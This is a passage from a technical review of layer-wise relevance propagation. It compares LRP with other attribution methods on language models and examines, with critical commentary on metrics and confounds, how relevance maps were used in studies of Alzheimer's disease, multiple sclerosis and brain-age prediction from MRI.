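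The other weakness is word order. A transformer has no built-in way to represent order, so it adds or multiplies in a code for each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rules gave this code no relevance, although the prediction partly depends on it. They treat each input as a token plus its position and add rules that collect the position's share of relevance. For LLaMa 2 7B, fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews, the area under the activation curve rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796 with the new rules. Positional relevance alone scored 0.771. Bakish and colleagues take this as proof that position carries a strong signal. It may also mean that the test barely distinguishes between rankings, since positional relevance alone came within 0.01 of AttnLRP, which leaves out position.

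### How LRP compares with other methods on language models

You et al. trained BERT, a widely used transformer, to classify SST and IMDB, and compared several methods on it using two measures. The first is the correlation with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single token is masked. The second is a deletion test, scored as the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. Integrated gradients, listed in the table below, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, and attention rollout multiplies attention weights across layers.

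| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| LRP, attention fixed | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |

Both LRP variants clearly beat the other two methods. Which variant is better depends on the measure. On SST, the rule with fixed attention agrees much better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP does slightly better on deletion. You et al. treat leave-one-out as the reference and trace most of AttnLRP's disagreement with it to the softmax step in the middle and later layers. Yet on IMDB, leave-one-out scores less than half as well on deletion as either form of LRP. Long reviews are repetitive, so removing any one word changes little, and the effect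 of removing one word is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. You et al. also acknowledge that masking tokens may give the model text unlike what it was trained on.

Arras and colleagues used grammar instead of deletion in their 2025 comparison. The subject of a sentence determines whether the verb still to come should be singular or plural. They collected about 29,000 natural sentences, found each subject with an automatic parser, and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. ALTI-Logit, a rival method, also divides up the output score but stops at the feed-forward layers instead of passing through them.

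| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| LRP, attention fixed | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP performs best by a wide margin on Llama but worse than both other decomposition methods on GPT-2. On BERT, the plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP. Larger GPT-2 and Llama models showed the same pattern, which Arras and colleagues could not explain, since the architectures share most of their components. The test assumes that a model which gets the verb right has used the subject. That is reasonable in most sentences, though a nearby noun with the same grammatical number could also lead the model to the right verb.

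Arras and colleagues also used a measure that checks the sign of each token's relevance. It counts the subject as correct if its relevance is positive, and any other token as correct if its relevance is zero or negative. Both forms of LRP scored between 0.23 and 0.45, below the 0.50 that random numbers achieve. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure rests on a wrong assumption about signs. Positive relevance on a word in a coloured text is therefore weak evidence by itself, because many words unrelated to the answer also get some.

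Users of current language models therefore have to choose a rule that suits their model. Much of the recent work makes the chosen rule easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to each operation in the computation graph that the software already builds, instead of to hand-labelled layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules while a model is producing its answer, aiming to reduce invented content. New competing methods are still evaluated with the old deletion test, as in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which blanks out either the most important tokens or everything except them in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

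*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) goes further and uses a perturbation test to choose the propagation rules. It covers models of gene activity in single cells, two of them built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. For each architecture, the researchers picked the combination of rules that did best when they masked the highest-ranked genes. They ranked the genes on separate sets of cells, which guards against a ranking that fits only the cells it came from. But a good score on the test used to choose the rules is not independent evidence that those rules are right.

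## What do relevance maps show about networks that detect Alzheimer's disease?

Researchers have mostly checked relevance maps of brain scans by comparing them with known anatomy, whereas with text they could delete the highlighted words and see the prediction fail. The hippocampus, which memory depends on, lies on the inner side of each temporal lobe. Alzheimer's disease shrinks it visibly on MRI scans, so a map that highlights it is reassuring. But the comparison tests the network and the explanation together, and a map can highlight regions the disease affects without reflecting what the network computes.

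### A network trained on clear-cut cases

Böhle and colleagues knew of no earlier use of LRP to explain diagnoses from structural MRI. They used 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy controls, with up to three scans per person, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private programme that supplies most of the data in this field. Patients scored above 0.5 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, and controls scored 0. This excluded people who scored exactly 0.5, who are the hardest to classify and for whom a doctor would most want help.

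Two scans of the same brain taken a year apart look much alike, so a network tested on people from its training data could score well by recognising them. Böhle and colleagues therefore divided the data by person, with 797 scans of 284 people for training and 172 scans of 60 people for testing. They tuned the settings on 100 scans of 36 people, who must be part of the training group because the training and test groups add up to all 344 participants.

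The network has four convolutional layers with 8, 16, 32 and 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, followed by two fully connected layers. During training, the researchers randomly mirrored the scans from left to right and shifted them sideways by up to two voxels. The final network correctly classified 91.00 per cent of the tuning scans and 87.96 per cent of the test scans.

They then made six maps of every test scan, one with guided backpropagation and five with LRP, setting β to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Most of their results use β = 0, the positive-only rule.

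### Three ways to measure a brain region

The three measures that Böhle and colleagues calculated for each region of the brain atlas have different distortions.

| Measure | Calculation | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total relevance in the region | Large regions collect more |
| Density | Sum divided by the number of voxels | A small hot spot disappears in a large region |
| Gain | Sum divided by the average sum in healthy controls | Very large when the healthy average is close to zero |

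Suppose a region of 100,000 voxels has a total relevance of 10 in a patient and 5 in the average control, while a region of 2,000 voxels has 1 in the patient and 0.05 in the average control. The large region has the higher sum, but the small one has five times the density, or relevance per voxel (0.0005 against 0.0001), and ten times the gain, or ratio of patient to control (20 against 2). If a different propagation rule reduced the control average in the small region to 0.005, its gain would rise to 200 with no change in the patient.

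Böhle and colleagues compared the ten highest-ranked regions across five values of β. The lists overlapped most when regions were ranked by sum, somewhat less by density, and much less by gain. They attribute the instability of gain to sparser maps at high β, since gain divides by the relevance in healthy brains, which becomes very small. The stability of the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the largest regions are likely to have the highest sums under almost any rule.

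The atlas introduces error into all three measures. It marks where the hippocampus lies in a standard brain, and warping a patient's scan to fit it is never exact. Böhle and colleagues expect atrophy to make the mismatch worse. Some of the relevance assigned to a shrunken hippocampus may therefore belong to the fluid or tissue next to it.

### Why do patients have more relevance than controls?

The patients' average LRP map contained much more relevance than the controls', and the sums for individual brain regions were consistently higher. Guided backpropagation did not separate the groups in this way, and its sums for several regions, including the white matter and the cerebellum, were higher for the controls. Böhle and colleagues take this as support for their view that only the LRP maps show evidence for the disease.

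Part of this contrast follows from conservation, though this is an inference from how LRP works and not a result in the paper. Every LRP map in the study divides up the Alzheimer's score, which typically lies between 0 and 0.5 in healthy people. If a patient scores 0.9 and a control 0.15, there is six times as much relevance to distribute in the patient's brain. Even an uninformative method that spread the score evenly over all voxels would show a gain of 6 in every region. The difference between the groups therefore mostly reflects the network's decision.

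The same reasoning applies to two other observations. Relevance densities varied more among patients than among controls, which Böhle and colleagues suggest could reflect subtypes of the disease. But multiplying a set of maps by six also multiplies their spread by six, so the difference in scale could explain the greater variation. Healthy people whom the network mistook for patients had relevance in similar places to real patients, but less of it, as one would expect if their scores were only just high enough for the wrong diagnosis.

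Guided backpropagation gave its highest values for misclassified people, most of whom were healthy. Böhle and colleagues explain this by the network being unsure about these people, so its decision could easily change. The softmax may also have contributed. If they computed the gradient of the final probability p, it includes the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. Uncertain cases would then have larger gradients everywhere in the brain.

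Differences between regions are more informative than differences between groups, because the total score cannot explain why one region gains more than another. The largest gains were in the transverse temporal gyrus, the hippocampus, the planum temporale and the amygdala. All four are in or near the temporal lobe, and the hippocampus and amygdala are well-known sites of damage in Alzheimer's disease. The transverse temporal gyrus and planum temporale are on the lobe's upper surface, and are not among the medial structures that Böhle and colleagues cite from earlier research. The gains therefore match the literature better for the lobe as a whole than for its individual parts.

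The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that studies using LRP or guided backpropagation consistently highlight the hippocampus and other temporal structures. However, the two Alzheimer's studies in its table both used 344 ADNI participants, so their maps show much the same brains, and their agreement is weak evidence that the finding holds for other patients.

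Dividing each map by its total relevance would remove the effect of the score and leave each region's share of the evidence. The video study calculated each frame's share of a prediction this way. For brain scans, it would show whether the hippocampus supplies a larger share of the evidence in patients or only a similar share of a larger total.

### Two patients with different maps

Böhle and colleagues call a patient's pattern of relevance across the brain regions a "fingerprint". To show how much fingerprints can differ, they looked at patients whom the network scored above 90 per cent and picked the two whose relevance densities across 25 regions were furthest apart. For patient A, the most informative regions were the superior temporal gyrus and several frontal areas, including the frontal pole. For patient B, the evidence lay mainly in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, the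 amygdala and the adjacent entorhinal area.

The size of the score cannot explain this difference, because both scores were high and the researchers compared the patterns by cosine distance, which depends only on the proportions, not the total. So the maps differ from person to person, as explanations of individual predictions should.

Böhle and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether the maps differ for medical reasons. Alzheimer's disease has subtypes that damage different parts of the brain, and patient A may have one of them. One test would be to measure whether patient A's frontal lobes had shrunk. Another would be to compare maps from the repeated scans, since a real fingerprint should look similar in the same person a year later. It should also look similar after the network is retrained, which can change the maps even when accuracy stays the same.

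The two patients were also chosen as extreme cases, so they show the range of the maps but not how common either pattern is. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) is more systematic. It applies LRP to a network trained on R2* maps, which are MRI measurements sensitive to iron in the brain, and sorts the relevance maps into groups by spectral clustering. Each group may correspond to a different strategy of the classifier, though not necessarily a medical one. The study calls for more work on how artefacts of image preparation influence the network. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* found a harmful influence of this kind from the common step of removing the skull from the image.

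### Does relevance follow the shrinking of the hippocampus?

Böhle and colleagues compared relevance in the hippocampus with its volume. Among correctly classified patients, the correlation was −0.560 (permutation test, p < 0.001), so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. With guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.096 and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.77).

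The correlation depended on the propagation rule. It was −0.562 at β = 0.25, −0.525 at 0.5, −0.457 at 0.75 and −0.361 at 1. Böhle and colleagues take this as a sign that low values of β are more biologically meaningful. They may be right, but the stronger correlation does not show that low values describe the network better. If healthy tissue next to the hippocampus lowers the network's Alzheimer's score, a map that leaves this out may correlate more strongly with hippocampal volume while describing the network less accurately.

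Rules can also differ in how focused their maps are. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease*, a review, describes work by Pohl and colleagues in which combining several rules produced more focused maps than applying a single rule throughout. A focused map is easier to read, but it too needs a separate check.

Three features of the comparison make the correlation hard to interpret. The first is that the amount of relevance in a region depends partly on the network's total score. Patients with more advanced disease tend to have a smaller hippocampus, and if the network also gives them higher scores, they will have more relevance in most regions. The correlation could then appear even if LRP distributed the score badly.

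Second, a correlation does not measure how much the network relies on the hippocampus. Suppose a linear model has an input x, the difference between a person's hippocampal volume and the healthy average, and w is the model's weight on x. LRP gives x a relevance of w · x. If w is negative, relevance and volume have a correlation of exactly −1, whether w is −10 or −0.001, even though at −0.001 the hippocampus contributes almost nothing to the decision. The gradient is w for everyone, so it cannot correlate with volume. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows why LRP has an advantage over a gradient method in this comparison for reasons that have little to do with finding the right region.

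Third, the test set contained only 30 patients, some of them scanned up to three times. If each scan counted as a separate data point, the points were not independent and the p-value is too low.

Researchers at the German Center for Neurodegenerative Diseases in Rostock addressed some of these problems in 2021. They trained a similar network on one scan each from 663 ADNI participants, of whom 254 were healthy, 189 had Alzheimer's dementia and 220 had mild cognitive impairment, a condition that often precedes dementia. They combined the last two groups into a single "disease" class. They gave the network maps of grey matter instead of whole scans, and adjusted the maps for age, sex, head size and the strength of the scanner's magnet.

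They then tested the network on 1,655 people from three other samples: 575 from a later phase of ADNI, 606 from an Australian study and 474 from a German one. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. The AUC was at least 0.91 for dementia and about 0.74 for mild cognitive impairment. This is much better evidence that the network learned something that holds beyond its training data than Böhle and colleagues had for theirs, although the later ADNI phase is not a fully separate source.

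Hippocampal relevance and volume had a correlation of about −0.86, far stronger than in the earlier study. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Rostock group ranged from healthy to demented people, and such a wide range of volumes tends to strengthen a correlation. The network also received grey matter maps, in which a loss of volume appears directly as lower values. Across ten networks, each trained on a different nine-tenths of the data, the median correlation was −0.84 but the weakest was −0.44, so networks with the same design can differ considerably in how closely their relevance tracks hippocampal volume.

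The group also compared relevance in the hippocampus with relevance across the whole brain. In the German sample, hippocampal relevance had a correlation of −0.87 with hippocampal volume (about 76 per cent shared variance). Whole-brain relevance, which includes the hippocampus, had a correlation of −0.62 with the same volume (about 38 per cent). Much of the association therefore comes with the overall amount of relevance, as expected from conservation, but part of it is specific to the hippocampus.

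An occlusion test provided some evidence that did not depend on LRP. The researchers moved a 30-millimetre cube through one healthy person's scan, halving the grey matter values inside the cube at each position to imitate atrophy. The predicted probability of disease rose most when the cube covered regions that the average LRP maps also highlighted. The researchers also added up the LRP relevance across the whole scan for each cube position. This total was highest when the cube just touched the important regions, so the high values formed rings around them. They suggest that the network responds more to thinning than to an even loss of tissue. It might also respond to the cube's artificial edge, and a test on one healthy brain is not enough to settle this.

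Hippocampal volume alone separated patients from controls almost as well as the network did, and the researchers concluded that the network had limited value as a replacement for this simple measurement. The similar performance makes the maps more believable, because a network that relies heavily on the hippocampus should perform about as well as hippocampal volume. But it also means that the maps mainly highlighted a marker doctors already used.

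### Comparing the maps with studies of atrophy

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, looked beyond the hippocampus and compared whole relevance maps with earlier research on where the brain shrinks. They combined 77 studies of 3,817 people into a single map of the regions that Alzheimer's disease affects, then trained networks on 502 ADNI participants, about half of them patients. The best network was about 87 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent for a linear SVM.

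For each explanation method, the researchers averaged the maps of all 502 people and measured how well the result overlapped with the map of atrophy. They used the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two areas' voxel counts. A perfect match scores 1, and two areas of equal size that share half their voxels score 0.5.

They also built an artificial test with a known right answer. They made 10,000 images from healthy scans, brightened the hippocampus by a random amount in half of them, added strong noise to all of them and trained new networks to tell the two halves apart. One version used a single person's brain, and the other used 250 people's brains. The table gives the best Dice scores. Guided Grad-CAM combines a guided-backpropagation map with a coarser map from the last convolutional layer.

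| Method | Atrophy map | Artificial, one brain | Artificial, 250 brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (β = 0.5) | 0.502 | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| Weights of the linear SVM | 0.479 | 0.694 | 0.744 |

Integrated gradients did best in all three comparisons. LRP produced the noisiest map of the real scans and put more relevance in the left hemisphere than the right. In the first artificial test, LRP had the lowest score, below even the weights of the linear model. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.5, so the positive-only rule that Böhle and colleagues preferred might have done better or worse.

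The overlap with the atrophy map is less impressive than the scores make it look. For every method, Wang and colleagues tried 17 levels of smoothing, including none, and 50 thresholds, then reported the best of the 850 results. This raises all the scores, because they chose the settings by looking at the map they were trying to match. They justify the search by noting that the atrophy map itself contains an unknown amount of smoothing. They had also removed white matter and the fluid-filled ventricles from the scans before training, which left the methods fewer wrong places to highlight. The gap between LRP and the linear SVM's weights is only 0.023, although the SVM map covered most of the grey matter until heavy smoothing brought out the relevant regions. *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025) later reported a lower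 score of 0.363 for the SVM's "activation patterns", which show how the image varies with the model's output. LRP's lead over the SVM therefore depends heavily on how one draws the SVM's map.

A more basic problem is that an atrophy map describes the disease, not the network. If two regions always shrink together, a network needs only one of them, and a correct explanation of that network would miss half of the atrophy map. If the network had learned a cue outside these regions, a correct explanation should also score low against the map. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, object that such studies compare every patient with the same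 fixed pattern. This is a serious limitation because the method's main attraction is that it explains individual cases.

The artificial test is stronger because only the hippocampus distinguished the two classes. Even so, a perfect explanation might not reach a Dice score of 1. Wang and colleagues smoothed the images after adding noise, so neighbouring voxels share some of it. A good classifier can use voxels just outside the hippocampus to estimate and subtract that noise, and relevance there would lower the Dice score. The results show that LRP roughly located the hippocampus, and that other methods located it more accurately in the same networks.

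### Maps of other dementias, and what doctors made of them

Singh and colleagues, some of them from the Rostock group, extended the approach to frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal and temporal lobes and often begins before the age of 65. They trained a network on 3,253 scans to distinguish healthy people, people with Alzheimer's dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and people with frontotemporal dementia. Unlike Böhle and colleagues, they explained the network's score for being healthy, to see how each person departed from normal.

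The researchers calculated the relevance density of each region and expressed it as a deviation from what is normal for a healthy person of the same age, sex and head size, scanned at the same magnetic field strength. They did the same for the region's volume and cortical thickness. Then they used an algorithm to divide the participants into two clusters without using the diagnoses. For healthy people and the Alzheimer's group, they measured how well the clusters matched the diagnoses on a scale from 0 to 1. Relevance alone scored 0.39, volume and thickness together scored 0.32, and all three scored 0.43.

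The high score for relevance has the same weakness as the index of explanatory power for text. The network learned from the diagnoses, and its relevance values contain information about its predictions, while volume and thickness come from the scan alone. Singh and colleagues also used the diagnoses to choose which measurements to include. The scores therefore do not show that LRP found anatomical information the other measurements missed.

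A comparison with later health is more convincing, because the network was not trained to predict it. In the cluster with more signs of disease, scores on a 30-point test of mental ability fell by 0.54 points a year, compared with 0.02 in the other cluster. The statistical model adjusted for each person's initial diagnosis, so the faster decline is not simply due to one cluster starting with more patients. But the clusters were based on all three kinds of measurement, and Singh and colleagues did not report how well volume and thickness alone would have predicted the decline.

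The maps are less clear where patients are scarce. Ramedani, Terli and colleagues (2026) collected scans of 5,928 people for *Hybrid multimodal late fusion frameworks for bvFTD classification in imbalanced dementia datasets*, but only 237 had the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia. They made the maps with the epsilon rule and averaged them for each group. For Alzheimer's disease, relevance was spread over frontal, parietal and temporal areas and the right hippocampus. For the frontotemporal patients, it was strongest in frontal areas and the basal forebrain, which broadly fits the disease. For healthy people, it was high in the hippocampus, the insula and the thalamus, which Ramedani and colleagues interpret as the network detecting that these structures were intact.

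The hippocampus thus appears in the maps for both Alzheimer's disease and health. From what they knew about the disease, the researchers attributed this to shrinkage in the first case and preserved volume in the second. Both readings are reasonable, since each map explains a different score, but the maps themselves show only the location. Böhle and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that a map does not show whether a network reacted to a region's volume, its shape or its combination with another region.

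Ramedani and colleagues also found that the frontotemporal maps varied more and were less consistently localised than the others. Possible reasons they give include the small number of patients, the imbalance between the groups and real variation in the disease. They advise against treating the maps as evidence of anatomical markers. Their network was also much less reliable for this group. Without extra training images or volume measurements, its F1 score was 0.39 for frontotemporal dementia and 0.64 for Alzheimer's disease. The F1 score combines the share of patients found with the share of positive diagnoses that were right.

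Böhle and colleagues hoped that relevance maps would help clinicians judge individual cases. Singh and colleagues discussed this idea with four radiologists and two neurologists in interviews of an hour or more. The radiologists found the maps of limited use because they have to describe abnormalities region by region, which a coloured scan did not do. They preferred short texts that named the affected regions and said how far each was from normal. The neurologists preferred summaries of a patient's risk group, with no more than three to five key facts at a time.

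## What did LRP find in multiple sclerosis, brain age and functional MRI?

Researchers can check relevance maps more exactly in multiple sclerosis than in Alzheimer's disease, because much of the damage is visible on each patient's scan. The immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres and leaves lesions in the white matter, which appear as bright spots in a type of MRI called FLAIR. Doctors use these spots for diagnosis, and a trained rater can outline them. Researchers can then measure how much relevance falls inside the outlines, without an average picture of the disease.

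### Lesions and other tissue in multiple sclerosis

In *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish 76 patients from 71 healthy controls using FLAIR scans. They held out about 15 per cent of them for testing. The accuracies they report correspond to a test set of 13 patients and 10 controls, so each patient changes the proportion of patients correctly identified by nearly eight percentage points.

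Because the sample was so small, they first trained the network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in 921 ADNI scans. They then continued training on the multiple sclerosis data and let all layers change, since the ADNI scans showed a different disease and were a different type of MRI. The table gives the results for the test group in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

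| Input and model | Patients correct | Controls correct | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion volume only, SVM | 76.92 | 100.00 | 88.46 | 94.62 |
| Whole scan, SVM | 53.85 | 80.00 | 66.92 | 66.92 |
| Whole scan, network without pre-training | 68.46 | 74.00 | 71.23 | 85.46 |
| Whole scan, pre-trained network | 93.08 | 81.00 | 87.04 | 96.08 |
| Scan with lesions filled in, pre-trained network | 92.31 | 48.00 | 70.15 | 90.92 |

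Pre-training improved the network's balanced accuracy by 16 points. An SVM given only lesion volume did about as well. Similarly, hippocampal volume alone nearly matched the Rostock group's network for Alzheimer's disease.

Eitel and colleagues made their maps with the epsilon rule. On average, 5.15 per cent of a test participant's positive relevance fell inside lesions, rising to 9.71 per cent among patients. Lesions made up 0.41 per cent of the training data, so relevance was roughly thirteen times as concentrated in them as it would have been if spread evenly. Brightness explains part of this, because under the epsilon rule a voxel's share of relevance is proportional to its value. But lesions are far less than thirteen times as bright as the tissue around them, so the network evidently responded to the lesions.

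Even in patients, however, about 90 per cent of the positive relevance lay outside the lesions. Eitel and colleagues call lesions the network's primary source of information, which is fair only in the sense that relevance was densest there. Some of the relevance outside may still be due to lesions, because the voxels were two millimetres wide and a network that detects the edge of a bright spot will also use the darker voxels next to it.

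Lesions next to the rear part of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles had positive relevance. Lesions next to the front part, and those that did not border the ventricles, tended to have negative relevance or none. A doctor would not ignore a lesion because it was near the front of the brain. The network may have learned where lesions best separated patients from controls in this small sample. If so, it could do worse on patients from another hospital.

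To check the maps, the researchers repeated the analysis with gradient times input and got very similar results. The agreement adds little support, because the epsilon rule with a small stabiliser is nearly the same method.

In a more useful check, Eitel and colleagues replaced every lesion with the average brightness of the healthy-looking white matter nearby and retrained the network. Balanced accuracy fell to 70 per cent, mainly because the network now misclassified about half of the controls as patients. The AUC fell much less, to 91 per cent, so the network still usually gave patients higher scores than controls. Relevance moved to regions with few lesions, such as the fornix, and to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain.

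The researchers conclude that the network can also use changes in tissue that looks normal, and they cite earlier evidence that multiple sclerosis damages these structures. The experiment supports this only in part. The patients were on average five years older than the controls, and ageing also changes the brain. The filling may also have left traces, since patients had far more lesion tissue to fill, but then relevance would probably have stayed at the filled sites. Finally, this network was newly trained, so its reliance on other tissue does not show that the original network used that tissue when lesions were available.

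### Explaining a number instead of a class

A network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan outputs a single number, called "brain age". Researchers study how far it differs from the person's real age. A brain age higher than the real age is more common in people with Alzheimer's disease, high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes.

LRP can start from an age estimate as it does from a class score, but the resulting map would be hard to read. If the network estimates an age of 65, LRP distributes all 65 years, and the map would mostly show why the estimate is 65 rather than zero. Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-modal Neuroimaging*, wanted to know why an estimate differed from the average, so they set the bias of the output neuron to the mean age of their participants, 57.32 years.

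The output neuron adds the contributions z_k of the neurons below it to its bias b:

f(x) = b + Σ_k z_k

The starting relevance is f(x). The basic rule gives the bias the fraction b / f(x) of it, which is b, and gives each neuron k exactly z_k. If the bias keeps its share, the relevance that travels down to the scan adds up to f(x) − b. For an estimate of 65 years this is 7.68, and for an estimate of 50 it is −7.32. Positive relevance therefore counts towards an older brain than the average participant's, and negative relevance towards a younger one. (Biases in the lower layers can absorb a little more.)

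The colours depend on the reference age. If the network estimates a brain's age at 50, the evidence is mostly "young" in a sample with a mean age of 57, but would be mostly "old" in a sample with a mean age of 40. Positive relevance in a 75-year-old is also not a sign of disease, since a healthy 75-year-old's brain should look older than 57.

The propagation rules add another complication. Hofmann and colleagues used a standard combination, with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. The epsilon rule gives a feature positive or negative relevance depending on whether it raised or lowered the estimate, and the positive-only rule then passes that relevance down without changing its sign. A voxel therefore has negative relevance if it helped to activate a feature that lowered the estimate. If healthy tissue instead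 lowers the estimate by keeping an "old brain" feature inactive, the map does not show that effect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested LRP on 2,000 simulated heads, drawn as rings, so that they knew which features marked age. They made the rings thinner at the inner and outer edges as simulated age increased, and added bright lesions from age 40. A two-dimensional version of their network estimated the ages with an average error of 2.80 years. The LRP maps highlighted the edges and the lesions, mostly with positive relevance for damage and negative relevance for intact matter.

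Some pixels had the wrong sign, because the network seemed to process whole areas together and gave a heavily damaged area the same sign throughout. The researchers inspected these maps by eye, without scoring them. The simulation is good evidence that, over larger areas, the signs mean what the formula implies, but a single red or blue spot could be misleading. Real brains are also a much harder case, since many parts change with age at the same time.

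### What makes a brain look old to a network

Hofmann and colleagues used scans from 2,016 people aged 18 to 82 in the LIFE-Adult study of the Leipzig area, after excluding those with strokes, tumours and other conditions. They trained ten networks on each of three types of MRI (T1-weighted images, which show anatomy; FLAIR; and susceptibility-weighted images, which are sensitive to iron) and combined the thirty age estimates. The mean error was 3.86 years. Combining the estimates of a second set of 45 networks, each given only the cortex, the deeper structures or the cerebellum, gave an error of 3.37 years.

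In individual maps, relevance was strong in and around the ventricles and along the outer border of the brain. Shrinkage shows in both places because fluid fills the space that lost tissue leaves. In FLAIR images, the networks also used white matter lesions, which become more common with age. The average relevance inside these lesions was higher than the average positive relevance elsewhere, but most of the total relevance lay outside them, as in multiple sclerosis.

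Hofmann and colleagues also report that nearly the whole brain contained meaningful information about age, but their test was too easy to pass. They took the absolute value of each voxel's relevance and tested whether its average across participants differed from zero. Absolute values cannot be negative, so even random relevance would have an average above zero. The differences between regions are more informative than the fact that almost all of them passed.

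In the study, people whose estimated age was too high tended to have more cardiovascular risk factors. This result comes from the age estimates and does not depend on LRP. The study's conclusion that accelerated ageing was more pronounced in the frontal lobe does depend on the LRP maps. The maps indicate that evidence for the excess years lay there, but measurements of the tissue would be needed to establish whether the frontal lobe had really aged faster.

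The treatment of iron shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of claim. The abstract of an earlier version, *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Human Neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), lists iron accumulations among the changes that the age estimates capture. The 2022 abstract mentions white matter lesions instead, and a caption describes the highlighted spots as "putative" iron deposits. Both versions reported the relevance, but LRP could not identify the substance.

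### Comparing relevance with anatomical measurements

In *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) compared the relevance maps with conventional measurements of the same brains. The full ensemble had a mean error of 3.88 years. The maps came from two of its parts, the T1 networks (4.31 years) and the FLAIR networks (4.13 years). For 1,855 participants, the researchers summed the T1 relevance in each region and correlated it with the region's volume or thickness.

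| Measurement | Regions with the expected association | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical thickness | 42 of 68 | −0.44 (right inferior parietal area) |
| Cortical volume | 44 of 68 | −0.40 (left inferior temporal gyrus) |
| Volume of deeper structures, brainstem and cerebellum | 19 of 19 | −0.52 (left cerebellum) |
| Volume of ventricles and other fluid spaces | 5 of 6 | 0.69 (right lateral ventricle) |

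The correlations have the signs one would expect if the networks had learned how brains age, with more relevance for old age where tissue had shrunk and fluid spaces had grown. But the correlation of 0.69 does not measure how much the networks relied on the ventricles. Ventricle size and relevance both rise with age, and Hofmann and colleagues did not adjust for age. A larger ventricle also covers more voxels, so its total relevance can increase even if the relevance per voxel does not.

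A negative result makes the maps more credible. Perivascular spaces are thin, fluid-filled channels around small blood vessels, and their total volume also rises with age (a correlation of 0.40 in this sample). If LRP highlighted everything that changes with age, these spaces should have stood out. In the T1 maps, their relevance was no higher than the brain's average. In the FLAIR maps, it was higher than the average of all voxels, but not higher than the average of voxels with positive relevance.

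Fluid is nearly black in T1 images, and a voxel with a value of zero gets no relevance under these rules, so the T1 result could have been an artefact. The researchers widened the outlines of the channels by one and then two voxels to include the brighter tissue at their edges, and still found no excess relevance. They suggest that the channels may be too subtle for the networks to detect, or may add little to the information from white matter lesions.

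Among the grey matter regions, the cerebellum had the strongest correlation between volume and relevance, even though earlier research had found that its volume changes less with age than that of regions such as the hippocampus. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the cerebellum was more important to the networks than expected. As with the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, a strong correlation does not establish that the region was important to the networks.

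The 2022 networks trained on only one part of the brain provide evidence that doesn't depend on LRP. With T1 images, the error in predicted age was 5.27 years for networks trained on the cerebellum, compared with 4.64 for the cortex and 4.53 for the deeper structures. The cerebellum therefore contains a good deal of information about age, though less than the other two parts. It is uncertain how much of that information the whole-brain networks used.

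### Do other brain-age networks use the same regions?

All of these maps come from one group of participants in one city. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce (2026), in *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, tested four publicly available models on 1,634 people from four other datasets. They applied LRP to the two most accurate models, Pyment and BrainAgeNeXt, using only scans of people without cognitive impairment. They then ranked brain regions by average relevance per voxel.

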